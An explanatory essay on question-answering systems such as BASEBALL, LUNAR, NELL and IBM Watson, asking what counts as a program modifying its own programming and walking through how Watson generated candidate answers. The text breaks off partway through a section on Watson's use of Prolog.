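# Question-answering systems such as IBM Watson, and whether they can modify their own programming

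## Question-answering programs and the parts that could change

A question-answering system is a program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. A classic search engine instead returns a ranked list of documents, which the user must read to find the answer. When asked "Who founded the House of Chanel?", a question-answering system returns a name rather than a list of pages about the fashion house.

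That makes both the program's job and the grader's harder. Graders can use a document's identifier to tell whether two search engines found the same one, but two question-answering systems seldom print exactly the same words. For this reason, TREC's *Question Answering Collections*, an archive of test questions from the Text Retrieval Conference run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes building a fully reusable test as an open problem.

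IBM Watson is probably the most famous question-answering system. In 2011 it beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, a game of knowledge and wordplay. That success raises the question of whether it can also modify its own programming. The answer depends on which part of the system counts as the programming. A running question-answering system has five parts that can change, and one of them changes with every question.

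### From BASEBALL to the TREC contests

*Baseball*, a 1961 paper by Green, Wolf and colleagues, described a program of the same name from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that answered questions about one season of American League games. The program read a question from punched cards, looked up each word in a dictionary, worked out the grammar, reduced the question to a short list of the facts it gave and the facts it asked for, and searched the game records for a match. For example, "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" became four entries: place unknown, team Red Sox, month July, day 7. The routines ran in a fixed order, each passing its output to the next. Programmers call this a pipeline, and Watson has one too. BASEBALL accepted only questions with a single clause and could not handle words such as "most" and "highest".

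Ten years later, the LUNAR system let geologists question a database of chemical analyses of the Apollo 11 moon rocks. *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) uses LUNAR as its main example. The database was a table of 13,000 entries, and geologists could ask questions such as "What is the average concentration of olivine in breccias?" At a demonstration in 1971, LUNAR answered 78 percent of the questions correctly. Another 12 percent failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary, and 10 percent because of real problems with grammar or meaning. Some later accounts credit LUNAR with 90 percent, which is right only if the clerical failures are counted as correct answers. The demonstration also left out comparatives and anything the database did not cover, and LUNAR never had a full trial in daily use.

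Both programs covered one small subject, using records that someone had organized in advance. The question-answering track at TREC, which began in 1999, allowed questions from any field and required systems to find the answers in plain text. NIST's *Overview* of the first contest describes it as the first large-scale evaluation of its kind. The best systems found a correct response for more than two thirds of the questions. Fairly simple word matching was enough when a response could be a paragraph of up to 250 bytes, but a 50-byte limit required more sophisticated processing. Voorhees (2001), in *The TREC Question Answering Track*, reported top scores of about 70 percent in the first year and 65 percent in the second, but considered the second year a large improvement because the questions now came from actual users and were considerably harder.

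By 2007 the contest had added lists, open-ended questions and a collection of blogs. *Overview of the TREC 2007 Question Answering Track* (Dang, Kelly and Lin, 2007) reports results on 360 short factual questions. The best system got 70.6 percent right, the next 49.4 percent and the third 28.9 percent. Entrants had two weeks to submit their results.

IBM's own system in these contests, PIQUANT, scored around 33 percent. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports that IBM spent four weeks adapting PIQUANT to *Jeopardy!* and then tested it on 500 old clues. It answered 13 percent correctly, and most of what IBM built next was new.

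### The *Jeopardy!* match

A *Jeopardy!* board holds thirty clues in six categories. Each clue is a statement that describes something without naming it. The answer to the General Science clue "When hit by electrons, a phosphor gives off electromagnetic energy in this ..." is "light", which the contestant has to phrase as a question. Some category names are plain subject headings, and others are puns, such as "tutu much" for ballet. Three players compete, and the first to press the buzzer after the host has read the clue gets to answer. Players gain the clue's dollar value for a right answer and lose it for a wrong one. Three clues in each game are Daily Doubles, which only the player who selects them may answer, after choosing how much to bet. The game ends with Final Jeopardy, a single clue on which all the players bet.

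The penalty for a wrong answer distinguishes this task from TREC's. A player who doubts an answer often does better to stay silent, so a program must estimate the probability that its answer is correct (its confidence) before the chance to buzz, which comes on average about three seconds after the clue appears. Ferrucci and colleagues estimated that a champion-level system would have to attempt roughly 70 percent of the clues and get more than 80 percent of those right. IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues that depend on pictures, sound or spoken instructions from the host.

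On January 14, 2011, at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown, New York, Watson won its Jeopardy! match against Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, another of the show's most successful contestants. David Ferrucci, who led the project, watched from the audience, and the public saw the result on television a month later. Over two games, Watson won $77,147, Jennings $24,000 and Rutter $21,600. Watson's best-remembered mistake came in the first game's Final Jeopardy, when it answered Toronto in the category U.S. Cities. The correct answer was Chicago, and Watson lost only the $947 it had wagered.

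Two games are weak evidence of how well a system answers questions. The outcome also depends on luck with the Daily Doubles and on the buzzer, where Watson's reaction time was hard for a person to match. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned before the match that a handful of games would not give a statistically meaningful measure. They preferred sets of more than 2,000 previously unseen clues. Watson attempted about 70 percent of those clues and got about 85 percent of its attempts right.

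Watson ran on ninety IBM Power 750 servers with 16 terabytes of memory. It held about 200 million pages of text and structured data, including the full text of Wikipedia. IBM's software had used the web earlier to enlarge this collection, but Watson played without web access.

### Five parts of a running system

Watson is too large to explain all at once, so it helps to start with a small hypothetical program that answers questions about capital cities. When someone types "What is the capital of Australia?", the program picks out the country's name and fetches the cities it has on file for that country. Each city has two scores between 0 and 1. One measures how often reference books put the city next to the words "capital of Australia", and the other measures how famous the city is. The program multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. It prints the city with the highest total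 if that total is at least 0.5, and otherwise prints "no answer".

| City | Phrase score | Fame score | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Sydney | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.76 |

The *code* is the list of instructions: find the country, fetch the cities, multiply, add, compare, print. If the owner wants the program to answer "Which country has Canberra as its capital?", a programmer has to write new instructions, because the existing ones only look up cities by country. Watson's code consisted of more than 100 techniques for analyzing language, finding possible answers and weighing evidence.

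The *weights* are the numbers that determine how much each input counts, here 0.8 for the phrase and 0.2 for fame. Training sets them, usually by running the program on questions with known answers and adjusting the weights until it gets more of them right. Swapping the two weights makes the program print Sydney, as the last column of the table shows, even though its instructions are unchanged. Watson used weights of this kind to rank its possible answers.

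*Stored data* is the information the program searches. If the row for Canberra is deleted, the best remaining total is Sydney's 0.34, which is below 0.5, so the program prints "no answer". If rows for Mongolia are added, the program can answer questions about that country, which it could not do before. Watson's stored data was the 200 million pages.

*Settings* are the adjustable values that govern how the program runs, such as the cut-off of 0.5. If the cut-off were 0.8, the program would give no answer about Australia. Watson had a comparable cut-off, which let roughly 100 possible answers per clue through to the stages of analysis that needed more computation. IBM's engineers could adjust it, but training had also helped to choose its value, so the line between a setting and a weight is less clear than in the toy example. The cut-off is still a setting because it does not determine how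 much any one piece of evidence counts.

The *working state* is whatever the program holds in memory while it handles a question, such as the typed question, the word "Australia", and the totals 0.78 and 0.34. It changes from moment to moment, and the program discards all of it when it has finished with the question.

### Which part is the programming?

Suppose the owner of the capitals program adds a feature that files every user correction and retrains the program's weights each night on all the corrections so far. After a month, the program may answer many questions differently, though no person has touched it since the feature was added. Whether it has modified its own programming depends only on what "programming" means. It has if the word means whatever determines the program's behavior, but not if it means the instructions, because the code that files corrections and retrains the weights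 is the same as on the first day.

The early systems had the same ambiguity. When BASEBALL encountered a word missing from its dictionary, it printed the word. Green and colleagues planned a later version that would let the user define the new word at a keyboard, using words already in the dictionary. This would have changed stored data, but some of BASEBALL's dictionary entries pointed to code. The entry for "winning", for example, named a subroutine that altered how the program treated the noun beside it. A user who defined "victorious" as "winning" would presumably have linked the new word to that subroutine without writing any code. The program's instructions would have stayed the same, but it would have run them on questions it used to reject.

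At the Stanford Research Institute, Cordell Green (not the Bert Green of BASEBALL) and Raphael went further and made such change part of their definition of a question-answering system. The system must be able to accept and store statements of fact, search them, and deduce answers that are not stored explicitly. If adding to stored data counted as modifying one's own programming, every system that met their definition would do so by definition.

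LUNAR did produce programs. It translated each English question into what Woods called a "disposable program", a short procedure that another part of LUNAR ran against the database to get the answer. A user could also ask for a change to the database, and LUNAR would carry it out in the same way. These programs were part of LUNAR's working state, though, and the grammar and translation rules that produced them stayed the same for the next question.

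In an earlier experiment, Woods wanted to show that his method worked on a database that nobody had designed for it. The handiest one was the grammar his own system used to analyze sentences. The resulting program could answer questions about this part of itself, such as "How many arcs leave state NP/?", where an arc is one permitted step in the analysis of a sentence. Answering these questions did not alter the grammar, and Woods describes no way to change it through questions.

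"Modifying its programming" is too broad a term for these cases. Strictly, self-modification is a lasting change that a program's own operation makes to its instructions. LUNAR's disposable programs do not qualify because they do not last, and BASEBALL's planned vocabulary does not qualify because it is not made up of instructions, unless a pointer to a subroutine counts as one. The capitals program's nightly retraining is a lasting change made by the program itself, but it changes weights rather than instructions.

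Self-modification is also easy to confuse with breadth and self-direction. A narrow system performs well only on the kind of task it was built or trained for, while a broad, or general, system can perform, or learn to perform, a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. A self-directed system chooses its own goals or tasks and acts on them without a request from anyone. A program could rewrite a line of its own code every night and still lack both properties, if all it does is name capital cities in response to typed questions.

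## How to tell whether a program can modify its own programming

The strict definition of self-modification combines several conditions. People who disagree about a particular program often disagree about only one of them, so it helps to check them one at a time:

1. Which part of the program changes?
2. Does the program's own operation start the change, or does a person?
3. Does the change last beyond the task?
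4. Does the change alter the instructions, or only values that the instructions read?
5. Can the program alter the procedure that makes the changes?

Computer scientists already use each of the distinctions in these questions, but the selection and order are new, so the questions are not an established test. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws most of the distinctions in a survey of agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks.

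A program modifies its own programming in the strict sense if its own operation starts a lasting change to its instructions. It need not be able to alter the procedure that makes these changes, but that ability affects how far the modification can go.

### What the questions separate

Ren and colleagues describe an agent at a given moment as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights of the language model and Σ is the scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model. They leave the agent's working state, X, out of the pair because it does not usually outlast the task. A change to θ or Σ counts as lasting even if someone can undo it.

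The useful distinction is whether a person has to step in for each change, since people wrote and launched every program and so in one sense start every change. The capitals program's nightly retraining starts by itself, although its owner set the schedule. The answer also depends on what counts as part of the program. If an engineer collects a month of corrections, runs a separate training program in the office and installs the new weights, the capitals program has not changed itself. Ren and colleagues use a broader definition, calling an update "self-induced" if the agent's own activity produced the material for it, even when a separate optimization program adjusts the weights.

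To tell instructions from values, it helps to ask what a programmer would have to edit to get the same result by hand. A programmer could swap 0.8 and 0.2 by editing two numbers, but would have to write new steps to make the program look up countries by city.

Alan Turing (1950) asked how a machine's rules of operation can change if they are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever its history. He answered that the full rules never change. Learning changes only less ambitious rules, with "only an ephemeral validity", and he suggested a parallel with the US Constitution. In the capitals program, the weights are like ordinary laws, and the retraining code that changes them is like the Constitution. Turing did not mention that the Constitution also contains a procedure for amending itself. A program can likewise contain code that rewrites its retraining code, but some layer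 underneath, if only the processor, stays the same.

Even a program that can change the code it uses to revise itself has limits. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) treats a program's solvers, stored data, training code and improvement code as all open to change. If every revision is itself a computation, the program can never become able to decide a yes-or-no problem that no program with the same outside resources could decide. The classic example is determining, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Lu's result does not limit how much faster or more accurate a self-revising program could become in practice.

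Ren and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a self-improving system must be able to change its learning procedure. Their history of the field classes Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as a learning system rather than a self-improving one, because its learning algorithm stayed fixed. Yet their formal definition of self-improvement includes lasting changes that a system causes in its own weights, even if its learning rule never changes. Asking separately whether a program can change its learning procedure avoids having to choose between these two standards.

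### Four cases

| Program | What changes | Who or what starts it | Does it last? | Instructions or values? | Can it alter the procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Stored data | A clerk | Yes | Values | No |
| Spam filter | Weights | The program, every night | Yes | Values | No |
| Just-in-time compiler | Code | The program | Usually until the program closes | Instructions | No |
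| NELL | Stored data, weights and inference rules | Mostly the program | Yes | Mostly values, with the rules as a borderline case | No |

A database is the simplest case. A clerk replaces a customer's old address, and the next letter goes to the new one. The program behaves differently from then on, but a person started the change, and the instructions for printing letters are the same. If the program instead collected new addresses from the post office every night, it would start the change itself, but it would still be changing only stored values.

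Suppose the spam filter gives each word a weight, and the weight for "invoice" is 0.30. A message containing the word gets a spam score of 0.7, but the user moves it back to the inbox, which the program records as a correct score of 0. A simple learning rule multiplies the error by a small step size and adds the result to the weight: 0.30 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.7) = 0.23. The next morning, "invoice" counts slightly less towards spam. The filter made this lasting change without an engineer, but it changed only the weight, and it will use the same learning rule and step size the following night.

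A just-in-time compiler translates parts of a program into the processor's own instructions while the program is running. Web browsers use one to produce, and switch to, a faster version of a function that a page runs thousands of times. The compiler creates new instructions without anyone asking, so it comes closer to self-modification than the spam filter does. But the browser normally discards these instructions when the page closes, and they are supposed to give the same results as the original code. A compiler that saves its translations to disk would arguably meet the strict definition, but only trivially, because the program would change only in speed.

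### NELL, a program that kept learning

Carnegie Mellon University's Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) is a much harder case. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reports that NELL had been reading the web around the clock since January 2010. Its researchers gave it a list of categories, such as "athlete", and relations, such as which athlete plays which sport, with about a dozen labeled examples of each. They also gave it 500 million web pages and a daily allowance of Google searches.

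NELL ran in a loop. Several reading components proposed facts to add or delete, each using a different kind of evidence, such as the spelling of a phrase or the words around it. Another component combined the proposals and assigned each a confidence level. NELL then retrained its reading components on the revised collection of facts. Carlson (2010) reports that the first version added 242,453 facts in 67 days, an estimated 74 percent of them correct. By July 2017 NELL had about 117 million candidate facts, but only 3.81 million of them were high-confidence.

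Most of what NELL added was stored data and weights, but it also learned hundreds of thousands of inference rules. One rule might be that if a person plays for a team, and the team plays hockey, then the person probably plays hockey. NELL used these rules to infer facts it had not read. They are the best reason to say that NELL did some self-modification, because programs in the language Prolog are made of similar if-then rules. NELL's rules were more restricted than a Prolog programmer's, though. They could add facts and influence what the reading components learned from those facts, but they could not change how NELL ran its loop or trained those components.

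NELL could also propose new relations, such as which drug has which side effect. It looked for pairs of categories that often appeared together in sentences and grouped the phrases connecting them. A trained classifier and then a person filtered the proposals, leaving 62 new relations. NELL then automatically started learning to recognize examples of each one. The first version had 55 relations and the later one had 461, so the researchers presumably added most of the extra relations themselves.

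NELL's designers also kept much of the program fixed. NELL could not learn to change its method for finding noun phrases in text, and Mitchell and colleagues list this kind of rigidity among its main limitations. It also could not redirect its own effort, so it kept searching for new countries long after it had found nearly all of them. It developed a strong tendency to classify phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", as positions on a sports team. Because NELL trained on its own conclusions, the mistake spread, and it had no easy way to detect it.

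One of the researchers' experiments helps show which part of NELL was changing. To measure how well NELL had read at twelve points in its history, they took its collection of facts from each point and had NELL retrain on it. This worked because the collection fully determined NELL's state. If NELL had been rewriting its own code, they would have needed the old code as well.

### Code and data in the same memory

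One could object that there is nothing to test, because almost any program could rewrite itself. Modern computers are stored-program machines, which keep instructions in memory as numbers, just like data. A program that can write numbers into memory can therefore write instructions, including its own. On this view, the capitals program and Watson have always been able to modify their own programming.

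A program can change its own instructions, and early programmers made use of this. In a February 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer then being planned at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing explained how a program might calculate the reciprocal of a number *a*. It starts with a guess *u* and repeatedly replaces it with *u* + *u*(1 − *au*). To find the reciprocal of 4 from a guess of 0.2, the program gets 0.24, then 0.2496, and so on towards 0.25. One way to make it stop when the error is small enough is to calculate a quantity that is 0 while the error is large and 1 once it is tiny, and to add this quantity to the instruction at the end of the loop. Adding 1 turns that instruction into one that takes the machine out of the loop.

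This program changes one of its own instructions, but the programmer worked out both versions in advance. The original has to be restored before the next calculation, so the change does not last beyond the task. According to a note in *Message from Len Shustek re Stored Program*, a post on a mailing list for computing historians, designers later added conditional branches and index registers, which sharply reduced the need for self-modifying code. A conditional branch lets a program choose its next step without altering any instruction. Index registers let the same instruction work on a different memory location each time.

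Turing also imagined a machine whose instructions could modify themselves when there was good reason, until they had "altered out of all recognition" and did useful work that nobody had foreseen. He saw this as a way for a machine to learn from experience, but he added that letting a machine alter its instructions "does not get us very far". The machine would still need a way to tell which alterations are improvements.

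The objection therefore rests on confusing what a machine permits with what a program is designed to do. A text editor can overwrite nearly any file on a disk, perhaps including its own, but that doesn't make it self-modifying, because none of its instructions make it edit that file. Showing that a program can modify itself requires identifying the code that writes new instructions and the conditions under which it runs, and the capitals program has no such code.

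The objection is right, though, that whether something is an instruction depends on how the computer uses it, not on where it is stored. A program that copies a file of if-then rules treats the file as text, while a program that carries out the rules uses them as instructions. This is why NELL's inference rules are hard to classify, and why it matters to name the program that carries them out.

### Weights as the program

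The objection from neural networks is harder to answer. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic, and its weights are the values in that arithmetic that training adjusts. In his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that these weights are a new kind of code, which would make training a form of programming. Programmers write conventional software line by line, but for a network they set a goal, provide examples and write a rough skeleton, and training then searches for weights that meet the goal. He pointed out that a typical network consists largely of two operations, multiplying tables of numbers and replacing negative results with zero. If one network recognizes faces and another plays Go using much the same operations, it seems odd to say that their programming is the same and only some values differ.

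If changing learned weights counts as reprogramming, then a spam filter that retrains every night reprograms itself, and so does NELL when it retrains its reading components. So would any version of Watson that learned new weights for its evidence without an engineer. This is a reasonable way to use the word, but anyone who adopts it should apply it consistently. A network whose weights stay fixed while people use it does not reprogram itself, however impressive its answers are. If engineers start the training, the engineers are doing the reprogramming. In Karpathy's account, people do most of the work. One group edits the examples, while another maintains the code that trains the network.

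Even if weights count as code, training ordinarily doesn't change the skeleton or the learning rule, no matter how long it continues. The skeleton determines which programs training can reach, and the learning rule determines how training searches among them. The spam filter can arrive at any set of word weights, so if weights are code, it can write any program of that form. But it cannot start to examine attached pictures, or count a lost job offer as a worse mistake than an unwanted advertisement, unless someone changes the code that reads messages or measures errors.

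There are exceptions. Ren and colleagues describe work from the early 1990s in which researchers made the learning rule itself adjustable, and a 1993 design by Jürgen Schmidhuber in which a network learned to modify its own weights. In such a network, part of the procedure that makes the changes can also change. A claim that a network rewrites its own learning rule could therefore be true, but it needs evidence about the network's design, not just evidence that the network has learned something.

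Karpathy extended his terms in a later talk, which Trencseni (2025) summarizes in *Karpathy*. He described the prompt, the text that a user gives a language model, as the source code of "Software 3.0". Taken literally, this would mean that everyone who types a question is programming the system. The system would still not be self-modifying, because a person starts the change, and for an ordinary question it ends with the conversation.

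### Common misjudgments

The most common mistake is to confuse learning with a program rewriting its own code. People usually point to a rising score or a better answer to a question the system used to get wrong, but new data or new weights could explain either one. Showing that a system rewrote its code would require comparing the code before and after and finding a difference that the system itself had made. NELL's reading accuracy, for example, improved over several years while its method for finding noun phrases stayed the same.

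Another mistake is to treat code written for a user as self-modification. If someone asks a system for a script that renames holiday photos, the new code goes into the user's folder, and the system handles the next request with the same code as before. LUNAR's disposable programs also left its own code unchanged, although LUNAR ran them itself. The distinction depends on where the new code goes and what later runs it. Some coding agents do save changes to their own files, so this reasoning doesn't apply to them.

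People also credit systems with updates that engineers made. A sentence such as "the system learned to do X in the new version", with no mention of who built that version, is a sign of this mistake. For its first six months, NELL only sorted phrases into categories and relations. Mitchell and colleagues later introduced two more tasks by hand, discovering inference rules and proposing new relations, once NELL had collected enough facts to make them feasible. An outside observer could easily have thought that NELL had found this more advanced work for itself.

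## How Watson found candidate answers

The first half of Watson's pipeline turned a clue into a list of candidate answers, which the second half scored and ranked. For example, one clue was "Robert Redford and Paul Newman starred in this depression-era grifter flick." The answer is *The Sting*, a 1973 film about con men. *Finding needles in the haystack*, by Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues, gives Watson's analysis of this clue and the queries it produced. The candidates named below are illustrations of the paper's general method.

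### Building the collection

Any text Watson might need during the offline match had to be in its collection beforehand. IBM's researchers studied sample clues, mostly by hand, to see what kinds of sources would help. They chose encyclopedias, dictionaries, thesauri, news articles and literary works, among others. Software then enlarged this collection in four steps, which Ferrucci and colleagues describe:

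1. Take a document already in the collection (a seed document) and retrieve related pages from the web.
2. Extract passages from those pages that make sense on their own.
3. Score each passage by how informative it is about the subject of the seed document.
4. Merge the best passages into the collection.

If the seed were an encyclopedia article about *The Sting*, the software might find a review that calls the film's heroes "grifters", a word the article may not contain. It would keep that passage and drop unrelated text such as a cinema's opening hours. The extra text presumably helped because clue writers seldom copy an encyclopedia's wording.

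The researchers also collected databases, such as DBpedia, which holds facts taken from Wikipedia, and WordNet, which records how the meanings of English words are related. They built another resource, PRISMATIC, using software that extracted relationships between words from 30 gigabytes of text (Fan, Ferrucci and colleagues, 2010, *PRISMATIC*). When a sentence called Aachen a German city, for example, the software recorded that Aachen is a city. Counting many such sentences showed that writers call Aachen a city or a town more often than a junction.

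Watson could not find a fact that was missing from all these sources, but having the fact did not guarantee a correct answer. When IBM tested PIQUANT on *Jeopardy!* clues, the collection contained the answers to more than 90 percent of them, but PIQUANT got only 13 percent right.

### Analyzing the clue

Question analysis began with a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. In *Deep parsing in Watson*, McCord, Murdock and Boguraev describe two components. One produced a grammatical tree, and the other used the tree to record the arguments of each verb or other predicate. In the example clue, "starred" is the verb, and Redford and Newman are its subjects.

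Watson next looked for the *focus*, the part of the clue that refers to the answer. Replacing the focus with the answer turns the clue into a complete statement. Here the focus is "this depression-era grifter flick", or just its main word, "flick". Replacing the whole phrase gives "Robert Redford and Paul Newman starred in *The Sting*." Later stages could search for text that supported the statement each candidate produced, right or wrong, and compare the results.

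The *lexical answer type* is the word in the clue that indicates what kind of thing the answer is. In this clue it is also "flick". At this point Watson recorded only the word. Other components later had to determine whether a candidate was a flick, which required connecting "flick" with "film".

Most earlier question-answering systems had a fixed list of answer types, such as person, city and film, and looked only for answers of the right type. IBM did not limit Watson in this way. To see whether a fixed list would suit *Jeopardy!*, Ferrucci and colleagues extracted the answer types from a random sample of 20,000 clues. They found 2,500 distinct types, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. The other 2,300 types appeared in only three or four clues each on average. About 12 percent of the clues had no explicit type. One of these describes a kind of embroidery that "sounds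 'harsh'" and refers to it only as "it". The answer is crewel, which sounds like "cruel".

Building a special database for each of the many rare answer types would have taken a lot of work for little gain. IBM instead let Watson propose candidates of any type and then check their types using several independent methods. This let Watson consider unusual answers, but the type checks could go wrong, and Ferrucci and colleagues call them a common source of critical errors.

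Relation detection looks for connections between the things a clue mentions. In the example, Watson found that Robert Redford and Paul Newman each acted in the flick. Its rules recognized a relation only if someone had anticipated the way the clue expressed it. Writing these rules took so much work that IBM concentrated on the most common relations.

Some clues are easier to answer in parts. One clue asks for the northernmost of the four countries that the United States had no diplomatic relations with. Watson could first run its whole pipeline on the inner question, which gives Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and then determine which of those is farthest north. Other clues contain two independent facts about the same answer. *Fact-based question decomposition in DeepQA* (Kalyanpur, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2012) includes a clue about a company that dates back to 1876 and in 1951 became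 the first in the United States to have a million stockholders. Few documents are likely to mention both facts, so it makes sense to search for each separately and favor a company that fits both.

A program can also split a clue in the wrong place, or split one that should stay whole. Watson could try several readings of the clue before one was chosen, on the assumption that the correct one would lead to better-supported answers.

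### Searching the text

Watson used the results of this analysis to write its search queries. The main query for the example contained the two actors' names, "star", "depression", "era", "grifter" and "flick". The names had a weight of 2.0 because they were part of the relations Watson had detected, and "flick" had a weight of 1.5. A shorter query contained only "depression era grifter flick", since a description of the answer is sometimes enough to identify it. "First 20th century US president" is specific enough, for example, but "French composer" fits too many people.

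Watson ran the queries through two existing search engines, Indri and Lucene. Murdock and Tesauro's *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson* explains a method that such engines commonly use, called term frequency times inverse document frequency. A document scores higher the more often it contains a word from the query, but words common across the whole collection count for less.

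The method has several versions, and a simple one is enough to show the idea. Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 documents. "Grifter" appears in 100 of them and "star" in 100,000. The inverse document frequency of a word is the logarithm, to base 10, of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. For "grifter" this is log(1,000,000 / 100) = 4, and for "star" it is log(1,000,000 / 100,000) = 1. Multiplying each word's count by this number and adding the results gives a document's score:

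| Document | Uses of "grifter" | Uses of "star" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article about *The Sting* | 3 | 2 | 3 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 14 |
| Article about astronomy | 0 | 12 | 0 × 4 + 12 × 1 = 12 |

If the engine only counted matching words, the astronomy article would rank first, with 12 matches to 5. Giving more weight to the rare word puts the film first. Lucene's scoring used both match counts and word rarity, and adjusted for factors such as document length, while Indri ranked text with a different statistical model.

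Watson searched the text in three ways, because the answer to a clue can turn up in different places:

- *Whole documents.* The answer may be the title of an encyclopedia article that covers most of the facts in the clue, as an article about *The Sting* probably would.
- *Passages from documents named in the clue.* The answer may appear in an article about something the clue mentions, such as Robert Redford.
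- *Passages from any document.* The answer may also appear in an article about something else, such as a history of films about swindlers.

Watson retrieved the 50 best long documents and the 5 best short ones, such as dictionary entries. It kept long and short documents in separate indexes because long ones had crowded out relevant short ones when they shared an index. It also took ten passages from documents named in the clue and ten from the whole collection, half of these from each search engine. IBM chose these numbers by experiment. Longer lists would have included more correct answers, but they would have taken more time and made ranking harder by adding wrong candidates.

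Chu-Carroll and colleagues tested whether the extra searches improved Watson's accuracy. Watson answered 54.9 percent of the test questions correctly with a single ordinary passage search and 71.32 percent with all its searches.

### Looking up answers in databases

A database lookup alone was not always enough for Watson to identify the answer. For the example clue, Watson could query DBpedia and the Internet Movie Database for films with Robert Redford and films with Paul Newman, then give a higher score to films that appeared in both sets of results. But this would favor the correct film and *Butch Cassidy and the Sundance Kid*, which also starred both actors, equally, because the lookup would not use the words "depression-era" and "grifter".

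Ferrucci and colleagues reported in 2010 that Watson could answer fewer than 2 percent of clues by direct lookup. Chu-Carroll and colleagues explain why the share was so low. The 20 most common relations, mostly about entertainment and geography, appeared in about 11 percent of questions. Watson detected about 60 percent of those relations and matched about 80 percent of the names to the right database entry, and its databases covered about 80 percent of the relations it needed. Multiplying these figures gives 0.11 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.042, or about 4 percent of questions.

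In their test, lookup put the correct answer on the candidate list for 3.53 percent of questions, close to that estimate. This is higher than the 2010 figure partly because the correct answer only had to be on the list, even if it wasn't ranked first.

PRISMATIC provided another kind of lookup. One clue asks which pair of sense organs a sea horse can move independently. Watson's text searches failed to find the answer because the fact is obscure. PRISMATIC could list the things that writers most often call sense organs, and the correct answer, eyes, was third. The list used no information about sea horses, so other components still had to find a reason to prefer eyes to the other organs.

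### Turning search results into candidates

A database lookup returns possible answers directly, but a text search returns documents and passages, from which Watson had to extract possible answers. For a document, it used the title, so the article about *The Sting* would yield "The Sting". For a passage, it extracted phrases that were also the titles of Wikipedia articles or, if the passage came from Wikipedia, phrases connected with that article's links and titles. From a passage about Neapolitan pizza, Watson would extract "Mount Vesuvius" and "water buffalo" but not "grow" or "ingredients".

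IBM chose to use the titles of Wikipedia articles as candidate answers because they include about 95 percent of *Jeopardy!* answers. It had first tried software from its TREC system that recognized more than 200 types of names and other expressions, but the software missed too many answers. Titles worked for almost any type of answer, but were less reliable for common nouns and verbs.

Where possible, Watson also recorded which article a candidate came from. "Naomi" could be a person in the Bible or a German electronic duo, so this record helped later components check the right Naomi.

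By the end of this stage, Watson usually had several hundred candidates. The researchers judged the stage by its *recall*, the share of questions for which the correct answer was somewhere on the list. Ferrucci and colleagues eventually aimed for about 85 percent recall within the top 250 candidates. In the later test by Chu-Carroll and colleagues, the correct answer was on the list for 87.17 percent of 3,344 new questions, excluding puzzles and other clues that needed special treatment.

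If Watson missed the correct answer at this stage, it could not recover, because the later stages only compared candidates already on the list. Without *The Sting* on the list, Watson would have had to choose a wrong film or not answer. The correct answer was missing for 429 of the test questions, or almost 13 percent. Watson got about 29 percent of the questions wrong, so failures to find the answer account for nearly half of its errors.

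In about three quarters of those 429 cases, the search had failed, typically because the clue contained a prominent but unnecessary detail. For example, one clue mentions the chef Mario Batali before asking which animal's neck provides a kind of cured fat, and his name dominated the search results. In the remaining quarter, Watson had retrieved a relevant passage but failed to extract the answer from it.

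### The soft filter

Examining several hundred candidates in depth would have taken too much computation. An early version of Watson, running on one processor, needed two hours to answer a single question. IBM therefore added a *soft filter*, which used a few quick tests to decide which candidates to study closely. One test might estimate how likely a candidate was to be a "flick". *The Sting* should score well and Robert Redford badly, even though his name would probably appear in many of the search results.

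Training determined how the filter combined its test results into one score. Roughly 100 candidates reached the adjustable cut-off and went on to detailed evidence scoring.

A quick test can give a correct answer a low score. Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of a clue about cell division in which the answer is "this liquid cushioning the nucleus". On a test of whether each candidate is a liquid, plasma scored 0.7 and cytoplasm, the correct answer, only 0.2. One difficulty was that text in Watson's collection described cytoplasm as a fluid rather than a liquid. A filter based only on this test, with a cut-off of 0.5, would have kept plasma and excluded cytoplasm from detailed scoring.

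This mistake would have been less final than a failed search, because Watson sent candidates that failed the filter straight to the final ranking. That is why IBM called the filter soft. Such a candidate could in principle still win, but without the evidence that detailed scoring might have found.

### Java, C++ and Prolog

Watson's developers wrote it in several programming languages, including Java, C++ and Prolog, according to EncycloReader's copy of Wikipedia's article on Prolog. The components ran within a framework called UIMA, which let each one add labels to a text for the next one to use. Fodor, a Watson contributor, identifies UIMA with Java in the course *Computers playing Jeopardy!*.

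Prolog matters most here because it lets a program add to itself while running. A Prolog program contains facts and if-then rules, and the standard command `assertz` adds a new fact or rule to those in memory. If Watson had used this command to add new rules for understanding clues, and had kept them, it would have modified its own programming in the strict sense.

Lally and Fodor (2011), in *Natural Language Processing With Prolog in the IBM Watson System*, show what IBM used Prolog for. Their example is a clue about a poet, which says that "he published 'Songs of a Sourdough' in 1907". Watson gave each important part of the sentence a number and turned its grammar into facts:

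- Item 1 is the word "he".
- Item 2 is the verb "publish", with item 1 as its subject and item 3 as its object.
- Item 3 is "Songs of a Sourdough".

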